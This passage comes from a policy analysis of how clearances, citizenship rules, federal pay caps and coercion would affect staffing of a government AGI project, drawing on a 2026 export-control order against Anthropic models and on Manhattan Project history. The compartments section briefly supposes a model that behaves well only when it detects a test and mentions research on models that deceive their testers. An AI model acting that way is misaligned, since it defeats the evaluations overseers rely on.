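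A separate guideline on foreign influence can still block applicants who raise no concerns about foreign preference. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (Foreman, 2026), an administrative judge at the Pentagon found no grounds for disqualifying an applicant over foreign preference but decided that concerns about foreign influence remained. For a naturalised researcher from China, having parents in Beijing would probably be a bigger obstacle than having an old passport.

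### Compartments

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but under the eCFR definition an authorised person also needs a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires the information. Agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Many of these compartments fall under either sensitive compartmented information (for intelligence) or special access programmes (often for weapons). The office that controls the material decides whom to admit. Jones found no published figures for how long these decisions take.

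An AGI project might put its training code in one compartment, its model weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) in another and its test results in a third. Suppose a tester finds that a new model behaves well only when it detects a test. The report would probably go into the third compartment, because it explains how to bring out the bad behaviour. An engineer who could fix the training method would then need permission to read the report, and a safety researcher on another team might never learn that it existed. One team could also unknowingly repeat another's failed experiment.

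Companies also restrict access to their models and code, but a manager can usually change a permission the same day. Compartments may slow safety research more than capabilities research. An engineer can make a training run faster while knowing little about the rest of the project, but a researcher studying why a model deceives its testers may need the data, code, weights and test results. The director could put everyone in one large compartment, but then any spy on the staff could read everything.

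### How many researchers are foreign-born, and how many are not citizens?

Foreign-born researchers can get a clearance if they are US citizens, though people often confuse them with noncitizens. A researcher who was born in India and became a US citizen in 2020 can get one, but someone with the same career and only a green card can't.

The usual figure for the foreign-born share of US AI talent is about 70%. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a July 2023 finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a group that includes Americans who studied abroad. The figure also seems to describe an older and more academic group than the staff of a frontier laboratory. In CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, about 74% of the top researchers held university posts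 while publishing their work, and most were late in their careers or retired. Lawfare reports that roughly 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were also born outside the United States.

There is less evidence on non-citizens, and none of it shows how many work at any laboratory. Lawfare reports that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. People from abroad make up 70% of full-time graduate students in those fields, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. But many of these students will become citizens later, and others will leave. Business Today (2026) counted 59 certified applications from Anthropic and 63 from OpenAI for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, in the second quarter of 2026. This confirms that both companies are hiring non-citizens, but it covers only one type of visa and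 three months.

About half of all immigrants in the United States are citizens. Foreign-born laboratory researchers are probably younger than the average immigrant and arrived more recently, so a smaller share of them are likely to be citizens. If 70% of a laboratory's researchers were born abroad, a reasonable guess is that about 40% of all its researchers are non-citizens, though 25% or 55% would not be surprising.

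### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

Suppose the government takes control of a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and immediately classifies all its research. The estimates below depend on five assumptions.

1. Of the 1,000 researchers, 300 are Americans by birth, 300 are naturalised citizens and 400 are non-citizens.
2. The laboratory itself already has a clearance, and 30 of the 600 citizens have personal clearances that they can use at once.
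3. The other 570 citizens all apply on the first day, and nobody leaves by choice.
4. For top secret, 30% of the applicants have clearances after six months and 85% after a year. For secret, the shares are 50% and 92%. DCSA publishes only averages, so these shares are guesses that roughly fit them. The rest are still waiting or have been unsuccessful.
5. Where officials allow interim access, 70% of the applicants get it within six months. This too is a guess.

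| Rule | First day | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret, final clearance needed | 30 | 200 | 515 |
| Top secret, interim access allowed | 30 | 430 | 515 |
| Secret, final clearance needed | 30 | 315 | 555 |
| Citizens only, no clearance needed | 600 | 600 | 600 |

At first, most of the loss comes from waiting for clearances, but after a year most of it comes from the citizenship rule, which faster processing wouldn't change. The top secret figure after a year is about 645 if 25% of the researchers are non-citizens and about 385 if 55% are. These figures don't account for compartments, which would further reduce the number who could work on any one part of the project.

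The figures are this harsh because the laboratory classifies everything overnight. A sensible government would let people continue unclassified work while they waited for clearances, or classify only the weights and the most dangerous test results. If just 100 jobs needed a clearance, the laboratory could probably fill them with citizens within a few months using interim access, and most of the other 900 people could keep working. The government could also grant waivers, as with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos with a clearance that security officers had opposed.

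### The order of 12 June 2026

For 18 days in June, the government applied a citizenship rule to a frontier laboratory's two best models. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had already considered a broader rule barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but that industry objections kept it out of an executive order earlier that month. That order set up voluntary government testing of new models before release. A week before the government imposed the citizenship rule, the president had offered in a memorandum to help willing companies vet their staff.

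On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it would now need a licence under export control law to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two were essentially the same model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of these removed and was meant for selected organisations working on cybersecurity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

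An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. It wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

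The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer that night, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Reactions were mostly hostile. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that applying the same rule to every laboratory might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who called export control a very poor tool for the purpose because it stopped allied governments from using the models for cyberdefence. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus expected many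 Chinese-born researchers to go home. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "cartoonish" but guessed that some people who worry about AI risk might welcome it as a way to slow the technology.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, was among the executives who negotiated with the government. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), while Fable 5 remained offline.

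On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious use. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

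Much less is public about the effect on Anthropic's research. Just Security confirms that the company stopped its foreign employees from using the two models. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that in the days before the order, the industry had been trying to ensure that foreign researchers could keep developing the most advanced models, which the order then banned at Anthropic. But no published account gives the number of employees who lost access or names a project that stopped. The letter named only two systems, so foreign staff could presumably still use the older models, and work on others may have continued. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. That is probably right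 about customers' access, but locking researchers out for a year could slow it.

The episode shows that the government can impose a citizenship rule quickly, with one letter and no new law. But it is a poor guide to how much security clearances would hinder a project, because a team could work around an 18-day restriction, and Americans at the company could keep working without a background check.

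The order may also have been narrower than a clearance rule. Export law normally treats permanent residents as US persons, so green-card holders may have been exempt, although Anthropic described the ban as covering every foreign national. The government's retreat is weak evidence of how much it values foreign researchers, since none of the promises Lutnick listed concerned who worked at the company.

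### Do clearances protect a lead?

The best argument for clearances is that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. A model's weights are computer files, and a thief who copies them gets most of what the developer spent years and billions of dollars producing. Vetting can uncover debts, lies and foreign ties before someone gets access to the weights, and continuous checks may catch problems that develop later.

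A government can also vet people in ways that a company can't. Just Security explains that under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers and let the candidate request a copy of the report. This makes it hard to check discreetly for links to foreign intelligence. If the government ran the check, it could keep sensitive findings to itself and tell the laboratory only whether to give the person access.

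Insider theft happens in AI. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while he secretly worked with Chinese firms. A clearance rule would have kept Ding out, along with every other non-citizen at Google. A check on outside business ties might have caught him without excluding the others.

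Clearances don't stop every leak. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held top secret clearances when they took classified documents. k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, which draws on DCSA data, counts 815 security violations at cleared contractors in the 2025 fiscal year. About 59% were data spills, in which classified information ended up on unclassified systems. With roughly 984,000 contractor staff under continuous vetting, that is fewer than one violation per thousand people, not counting any that went unnoticed. Clearances also do little to stop hackers, who don't need to work at the laboratory.

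A clearance rule would have to prevent enough theft to make up for the delay it causes. Suppose the project is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, clearances would delay it by three months, and a theft would wipe out its whole lead. If the chance of theft without clearances is 40%, the expected lead is 7.2 months. Clearances would cut the lead to nine months, so they would have to reduce the chance of theft to below 20% to increase the expected lead. If the chance was under 25% to begin with, even perfect protection would not make up for the delay. No public estimate shows how much clearances reduce the risk at an AI laboratory, so it's hard to say which case is closer to the truth.

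A graded system might provide most of the protection while excluding fewer people. Just Security recommends light screening for most foreign employees, closer screening for those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, and the strictest checks for the few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards. Screening would focus on a person's contacts and conduct, as some US arms-export rules already do, though Chinese nationals would still face licensing problems and might have to stay out of weapons-related tests. In the laboratory of 1,000, this would keep most of the 400 non-citizens at work. Graded screening would not make anyone eligible for top secret material, so it could work in a government project only if officials left most of the research unclassified.

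## Would government pay and control drive researchers away?

Even among researchers who meet the clearance and citizenship rules, pay and government control would affect who wants to work on a government AGI project. Low federal pay mainly keeps people from joining, while unwelcome orders are more likely to make them quit or work less hard. Pay would be a serious problem if the government ran the laboratory as an agency, but a small one if it contracted with companies, because researchers would keep their company salaries. There is less evidence about the effect of control, but so far AI researchers have been much more willing to sign petitions against government demands than to resign over them.

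### What the government can pay

The General Schedule sets the pay of most federal professionals. It has 15 grades of ten steps each and adds a supplement for local labour markets, which ranges from 17% to 46% in 2026. By law the total can't exceed $197,200. In Dallas the top three steps of the highest grade all pay that amount, according to the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, the nuclear regulator's version of the schedule.

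Senior scientists can move to a separate pay scale, with a ceiling of $228,000 at agencies that have an approved appraisal system. Bonuses can raise their total pay to $292,300, the vice president's official salary. These figures come from *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026), a notice from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring and pay. Staff on the General Schedule can also earn bonuses, normally up to 25% of salary. But their total pay must stay within the top rate for senior officials, now $253,100, as Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood point out in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute.

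The main exception is critical position pay, which lets an agency pay more for a job that needs extremely rare expertise. The usual ceiling is again $253,100, but OPM's director can approve more, and the law sets no maximum. In May 2026 President Trump approved up to 400 posts at up to $400,000, the president's own salary. In *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), describes this as the first time any administration has gone above the usual ceiling. The posts are for people who can run investment deals in minerals, semiconductors and shipyards, so AI researchers would need a new approval.

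The law also allows only 800 posts at the higher rates across the whole government at any time, and the May order could fill half of them. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that agencies already had permission for another 65 in 2025, though they used it for only 25 people. If the government filled every post it has approved, about 335 would remain, too few for a laboratory of 1,000 researchers. A new rule in August made the higher rates easier to request but could not change the limit of 800.

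The extra pay is also insecure. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, tells agencies they can reduce or end it without a right of appeal, provided they warned the employee in advance that it was temporary. Employees who receive the extra pay get no local supplement.

### One researcher's choice

Anthropic offers the best comparison, because it had to publish its costs before it could sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that its employees cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per person per month. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), adds that the company had 5,300 staff and that $1.1 billion of the cost was equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. The rest, which covered wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $450,000 per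 person a year. So even without equity, the average employee costs more than twice the General Schedule cap.

Anthropic's staff cost it an average of about $1.29 million each a year. A senior researcher probably costs more, since the average includes people in sales and administration.

| Federal route | Most it can pay in 2026 | Anthropic's average cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule salary | $197,200 | 6.5 |
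| Senior scientific salary | $228,000 | 5.6 |
| Critical position pay, usual ceiling | $253,100 | 5.1 |
| Senior scientific salary with bonuses | $292,300 | 4.4 |
| Critical position pay, ceiling approved in May | $400,000 | 3.2 |

These multiples slightly overstate the gap because the company's figure includes benefits and payroll taxes and the federal figures don't. Adding a third to the General Schedule salary to cover those costs would reduce the first multiple to about 4.9.

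The stock a researcher already holds may matter more than the annual pay gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied all outstanding employee options and stock units by Anthropic's November offering price of $83, which works out to about $43.9 million per worker. This doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, and some of the stock probably belongs to people who have left. Holdings also vary widely. Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (2026) reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more.

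If a researcher has $10 million of company stock and half of it has not yet vested, they would forfeit $5 million by leaving, or about 25 years' pay at the General Schedule cap.

Government pay is less likely to deter the richest researchers. Someone with $100 million can easily afford to work for $197,200 a year, and Fore notes that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But pay caps are likely to deter mid-career researchers, who have San Francisco mortgages and have yet to receive most of their stock.

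Paying 1,000 researchers the Anthropic average would cost about $1.3 billion a year, far less than an AGI project would spend on chips. A 2025 report on crisis hiring from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued that keeping even hundreds of specialists at private salaries would be prohibitively expensive for federal budgets. That is true for a small agency, but not for an AGI project. The main obstacles to matching company pay are the legal limits on federal salaries and the politics of changing them. Members of Congress earn $174,000 and may be reluctant to vote to pay a researcher seven times as much. A contractor-operated laboratory would avoid much of this difficulty.

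### Selling the shares

A researcher who accepts the pay cut may also have to give up stock. According to the Office of Government Ethics, a criminal statute bars federal employees from participating personally and substantially in official matters in which they have a financial interest. For shareholders, the office says, this covers any particular matter with a "direct and predictable effect" on the company's finances, even if the share price would not move.

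A researcher on a government AGI project who owned Anthropic stock could hardly avoid work that affects the company, because the project would compete with Anthropic, buy from it or give it orders. The researcher would have to stay out of that work, obtain a waiver or sell the stock. Employees who sell can be given a certificate of divestiture, which lets them postpone capital gains tax by putting the money into permitted assets such as diversified funds. The certificate doesn't compensate them for unvested stock.

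The administration has partly solved the pay problem for Tech Force, a programme that OPM announced in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists at a time for one or two years. Some of these fellows take unpaid leave from their companies. In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (March 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that fellows on such leave can generally keep receiving stock that their company awarded before they joined the government. New awards during government service might break the law, and the opinion does not consider stock from start-ups.

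The opinion also assumes that fellows stay out of any matter affecting their own company. This matters little for a fellow modernising a benefits website, but it could rule out most of the job for an AGI researcher on leave from a frontier laboratory.

If the state bought a whole laboratory, most of this conflict would disappear, because the state would buy the employees' shares along with everyone else's. The rules on selling shares are therefore a much bigger obstacle for a new project that recruits from the companies than for a nationalised laboratory. But a buyout would create another problem, because it would give hundreds of researchers enough cash to retire just as the government became their employer.

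### The wait for a job

Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, and OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* set a target of 80 days. OPM lets agencies skip most of the usual ranking procedures for AI jobs until 2028, but the Institute for Law & AI found that expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Salvador and colleagues think it is harder to find good people who want to apply, a problem that faster hiring would not fix.

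Job security used to make up for some of the low pay, but the government has recently made its jobs less secure. According to GAO, about 134,000 federal employees left in the first half of 2025 and only 66,000 joined, while another 144,000 got approval to resign by the end of the year.

Tech Force offers some evidence that people will still apply. Salvador and colleagues report that it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. By June 2026, six months after the announcement, it had hired only about 200 people, according to Kupor, and just one had come directly from a partner company. Slow hiring is a likely reason for the gap, but expressing interest takes only a few minutes, and many of the 35,000 may have been unsuitable. OPM described the typical recruit to the Justice Department as young and relatively inexperienced, so Tech Force is a poor guide to whether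 a senior researcher at OpenAI would join.

### Two government institutes as employers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main federal office that tests advanced AI models. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, part of it from a two-year loan, and estimates it needs $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The estimate allows about $350,000 per technical employee, based on the top salary on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, plus overhead. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more than the General Schedule allows.

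The centre has also been an insecure place to work. Frazier (2025) reported in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that in February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST staff who were still on probation. Most federal recruits start on probation, so such cuts fall hardest on a new office that has just finished hiring. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. President Biden's government had been trying to recruit more than 500 AI and data specialists in a year. Frazier expected the planned dismissals to make other experts reconsider government work.

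Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI and has had more success as an employer. It recruited senior people from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist. The British government let the institute pay technical staff an allowance on top of normal civil service salaries. Advertisements for its most senior research posts have offered up to about £145,000, roughly half from the allowance. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match the share of the national budget that Britain spends on the institute.

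A salary of £145,000 is roughly $190,000, slightly below the General Schedule cap, so the institute attracted experienced researchers with pay that the American government could already offer. The institute could also offer them early access to unreleased models, work they thought important and ministers who wanted the results. But testing models takes far fewer people than building them. The institute never had to hire hundreds of experts at training large models, the researchers companies compete hardest for, so its success is weaker evidence about a project that would have to.

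### Could coercion slow a laboratory?

If the government left salaries alone and took control through orders and contracts, pay caps would matter much less, but researchers might still object to what officials told them to do. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who spent a few years in technical work at a frontier laboratory, gives the fullest account of the consequences. The essay is a thought experiment with invented details.

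In the scenario, the government forces Anthropic to make a version of Claude that no longer refuses certain military and surveillance requests. Staff work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, but they don't go on strike. The new version takes twice as long as usual to make. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended. These researchers have strong convictions and enough money to quit, and the order affects their work most directly. Managers have to reorganise the teams, and the replacements have to learn fragile systems that only the people who left understood.

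Investors now see a political risk and value the company less, which makes it harder for the company to pay for the compute it has promised to buy. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, regular reports and more classified work. Clearance rules then divide the staff into those who can do the classified work and those who can't. People who came for the money leave as their shares lose value, and customers leave too. The government ends up controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind its rivals.

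Each step is plausible, but some have much more evidence behind them than others. Nobody has measured the quiet loss of effort, and officials would have trouble detecting it. Government control doesn't always cause it. The scientists at Los Alamos worked extremely hard under military rule because most of them believed in the purpose. Staff at an AGI laboratory might do the same if they thought China was about to overtake them.

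The idea that safety researchers would leave first has better support. Senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after leaving over disagreements about safety. In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's main alignment team resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and then joined Anthropic. Both groups objected to a company's own decisions and had somewhere else to go, but a government order to weaken a model's safeguards would probably provoke the same kind of person.

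OpenAI then broke up the alignment team and within four months released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. This complicates the scenario, because losing a few alignment researchers evidently need not slow a company's model development much. It could still make the models less safe, so the first departures from a coerced laboratory might reduce its caution more than its speed.

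### Petitions and resignations

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, researchers had a real government demand to react to. Slashdot reports that 856 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their bosses not to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors, so they were objecting to the government's aims rather than defending their own employer.

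The letter is better evidence of what researchers dislike than of what they would do about it. The signatories were well under 1% of Google's total staff, although they may have been a much larger share of its AI researchers. OpenAI later accepted its own Pentagon contract. An earlier case at Google suggests that few signatories of such letters resign. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen quit. The petition succeeded even with so few resignations, as Google decided not to renew the contract.

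Staff have much more power when nearly all of them threaten to leave together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to all of them, and because the crisis put an upcoming sale of employee shares at risk. Officials who took over a laboratory and replaced its chief executive could face a similar revolt if another company was free to hire the staff.

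The funding step in jhallard's scenario has matched events least well. In the essay, jhallard argues that the mere possibility of nationalisation would make investors revalue the whole industry. But in November, after the Pentagon's threats, the June order and the president's talk of public stakes, Anthropic still sold shares at a price that put it among the most valuable companies in the world.

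Anthropic also kept its customers. By Yang's account, its staff costs in the first nine months of the year were $4.8 billion, or 15% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $32 billion. Its workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

These results cover only the early stages of coercion. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, never took seats on its board, and soon withdrew the June order. Investors may have bet that officials would keep backing down. An order that lasted a year could frighten investors much more.

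### Does Meta show that money is not enough?

In 2025 Meta tried to regain a leading position in AI by hiring researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with packages worth tens of millions of dollars. Salvador and colleagues cite a reported offer of as much as $1.5 billion. Meta had still not rejoined the leading American laboratories when jhallard wrote in early 2026. As of December, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

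The essay's explanation is that a team depends on a particular mix of researchers, leaders and purpose, and on knowledge that nobody has written down. It also argues that money matters less to people who are already rich. OpenAI hired excellent researchers in its early years as a non-profit, when it could offer little financial upside. If this is right, a government that matched private salaries might still fail to assemble a good team.

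Meta is only one company, and it may have failed for reasons unrelated to hiring, such as poor technical choices. Elon Musk's xAI seems to be a partial counterexample. It started in 2023, spent enormous sums on people and chips, and reached the edge of the leading group by early 2026, in jhallard's own ranking. Meta's experience shows that high pay doesn't guarantee success, but it gives no reason to think a laboratory could succeed while paying a fifth of what its rivals pay.

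Taking over an existing laboratory seems safer than starting a new one. A takeover keeps the team together, at least at first, while a new project would have to recruit people one by one, as Meta did, but with much less money.

### What would keep researchers there?

A government project could attract researchers with more than money. It could have more compute than any company, especially if the state combined the chips of several laboratories, and researchers care a great deal about how many experiments they can run. It could also offer access to secret data and the prestige of a national mission. Some people would rather build AGI for an elected government than for shareholders. The British institute has recruited at least a few senior people with such attractions.

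The government could also remove researchers' alternatives. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so today a researcher who dislikes government control can usually join a rival within weeks. If Congress banned private frontier development, or the president used the Defense Production Act to give the official project most of the country's compute, that option would largely disappear. Pay would also matter less, because nobody else could make a comparable offer for the same work.

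A ban on rival projects is the strongest reply to the worry about departures, but researchers could still retire, start a company that uses existing models, work in finance or move to a laboratory abroad. jhallard considers an exodus to foreign laboratories and open-source projects one of four likely outcomes. A ban might also keep researchers from leaving but couldn't make them work 80 hours a week.

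Immigration rules give the government further power over some researchers. Officials could renew visas faster for people at approved laboratories, as jhallard points out, and a researcher on a work visa can't easily resign in protest. But a classified project would exclude non-citizens, the people over whom the government has the most power. A project that kept most of its research unclassified could use this power, though frightened employees rarely do their best research.

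How many researchers would leave depends heavily on how the state takes control. If it worked through contracts and left salaries and stock alone, a reasonable guess is that a laboratory would lose 5% to 10% of its researchers in the first year beyond normal turnover, with alignment researchers among the first to go. If it turned the laboratory into an agency and put everyone on federal pay while rivals stayed open, losing a third or more would not be surprising. Clearance rules would add to these losses. The losses would matter less as AI systems took over more of the research, a change that jhallard accepts would weaken the staff's bargaining position.

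### Reserves and surge hiring

Several proposals are meant to let AI experts work for the government without giving up their careers. Salvador and colleagues want a Tech Force Reserve whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. They suggest spending $100 million on a trial at the Pentagon. They would also let each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal hiring and pay rules, as the Pentagon can already do with a limited number of specialists.

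The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps for emergencies such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. The government would vet and clear members in advance, so background checks, the slowest part of hiring, would not cause delays when they were needed. It would also train members together and protect their civilian jobs, as it does for military reservists. The institute also suggests paying contractors to keep experts on call.

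Agencies' existing legal powers to bring in outside experts are a poor substitute. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but not from for-profit companies, which employ many of the relevant people. They can appoint outside consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency can't split the person's salary with their employer.

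A reserve of researchers lent by companies would help a government AGI project only in limited ways. Conflict-of-interest rules would still apply to its members, including those with stock in a frontier laboratory. Companies would be least willing to lend researchers in a crisis, when the companies themselves needed them most. And 130 days a year is too little for someone responsible for training a model, because colleagues would have to take over unfinished work each time that person returned to the company. Reservists would be more useful as independent testers, who could spend a few weeks examining a new model before the project's leaders decided whether to continue.

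## Could a determined government bypass its own rules?

Most federal rules on buying, hiring and secrecy have exceptions, and leaders who care enough about a result use them. The delays of ordinary programmes may therefore be a poor guide to a project that a president regards as a national emergency. The Manhattan Project got round nearly all the rules that would have slowed it, and a president could do much of the same today. Purchasing delays would then probably shrink from as much as a year to a few months. Pay would be harder to fix, because the government would be competing with companies that offer AI researchers millions of dollars, and the Manhattan Project had no private competitors trying to hire physicists to build a bomb.

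### Materials and contracts in wartime

The atomic bomb project was slow at first, even with the president's support. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, his chief science administrator, to move quickly on research but to ask again before starting production. The Army took over construction the following summer, and its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee although the scientists pressed him to buy it at once. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes that summer as troubled, with nobody able to settle disputes between the scientists and the Army. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days, he acted to obtain the site.

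Groves also needed steel, copper and machine tools, as did every other war programme, and factories filled orders by priority rating. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a report recommending the highest priority for the most promising bomb plants once their designs were far enough along, but in July the project received only an AA-3 rating. Manhattan District (1947), the project's official history, explains that a higher rating might have drawn attention to a secret. On 19 September Groves brought Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, a letter to sign that granted access to the top rating, AAA. Nelson resisted until Groves threatened to go to Roosevelt, according to a history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that later enriched uranium for the bomb.

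A week later Groves had formal authority to put an AAA rating on any order that would otherwise arrive late. The project's general rating stayed lower and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific advisers, considered AAA a turning point, according to the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant’s Interview*. Roosevelt had backed the project for months by then, but his support did little for its supplies until a forceful official turned it into a rating that factory managers had to obey.

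The government dropped the requirement for competitive bidding sooner. Congress passed the First War Powers Act 11 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and nine days later Roosevelt's (1941) *Executive Order 9001* let the War and Navy departments sign contracts without advertising or bids. Under the order, contractors still had to obey labour laws on wages and hours, their fixed fees could not normally exceed 7% of the estimated cost, and departments could spend only what Congress had provided.

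These powers let Groves choose the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plant, but he still had to persuade it to take the job. Its managers thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The Nuclear Museum recounts that Groves won them over in November 1942 by appealing to patriotism. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar for a plant that cost $350 million, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the company was still suffering from accusations of profiteering in the First World War, and that it promised to leave the bomb business afterwards.

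DuPont insisted on protection from losses. Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, which excerpts Groves's memoir, describes a letter initialled by Roosevelt that made the government responsible for the work's unusual hazards. An AI company today would probably ask for similar protection and a much larger fee than DuPont's.

Groves skipped technical steps as well as legal ones. In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped one method of producing bomb material and took three others to full scale without pilot plants, because they could not tell which would work first. They spent more money this way than if they had tested the methods before building factories, but they saved time.

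The Manhattan Project took 34 months to get from Groves's appointment to the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945. It had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Atomic Archive, or roughly $40 billion in today's money.

### Universities, companies and the clearance of Oppenheimer

Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists never joined the civil service. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes Los Alamos as a University of California laboratory working under a federal contract. Groves first wanted to make its scientists uniformed officers. He gave up the plan because many of the people J. Robert Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly, according to a laboratory history held by OSTI, the Energy Department's archive of technical reports.

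Groves had little faith in the civil service either. Some scientists in Chicago told him they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves with 50 to 100 junior engineers, and that the civil service might then run it. In his memoir, which Isegoria also excerpts, he called the idea absurd because construction eventually needed 45,000 workers and strained even DuPont.

The government also relaxed its security rules to let Oppenheimer run Los Alamos. He took charge in early 1943 with only an interim clearance, although he had given money to causes that communists supported and his wife and brother had been party members. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported on 29 June that Oppenheimer might still have links to the party. Pash offered three options: replace him, train a deputy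 who could take over, or warn him and give him bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash recommended the third.

Groves ordered the clearance on 15 July, 16 days after the report. Back in Washington, he directed officials to issue it without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". He testified in 1954 that his security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him". One general willing to take the blame was enough to make one of the project's clearest exceptions.

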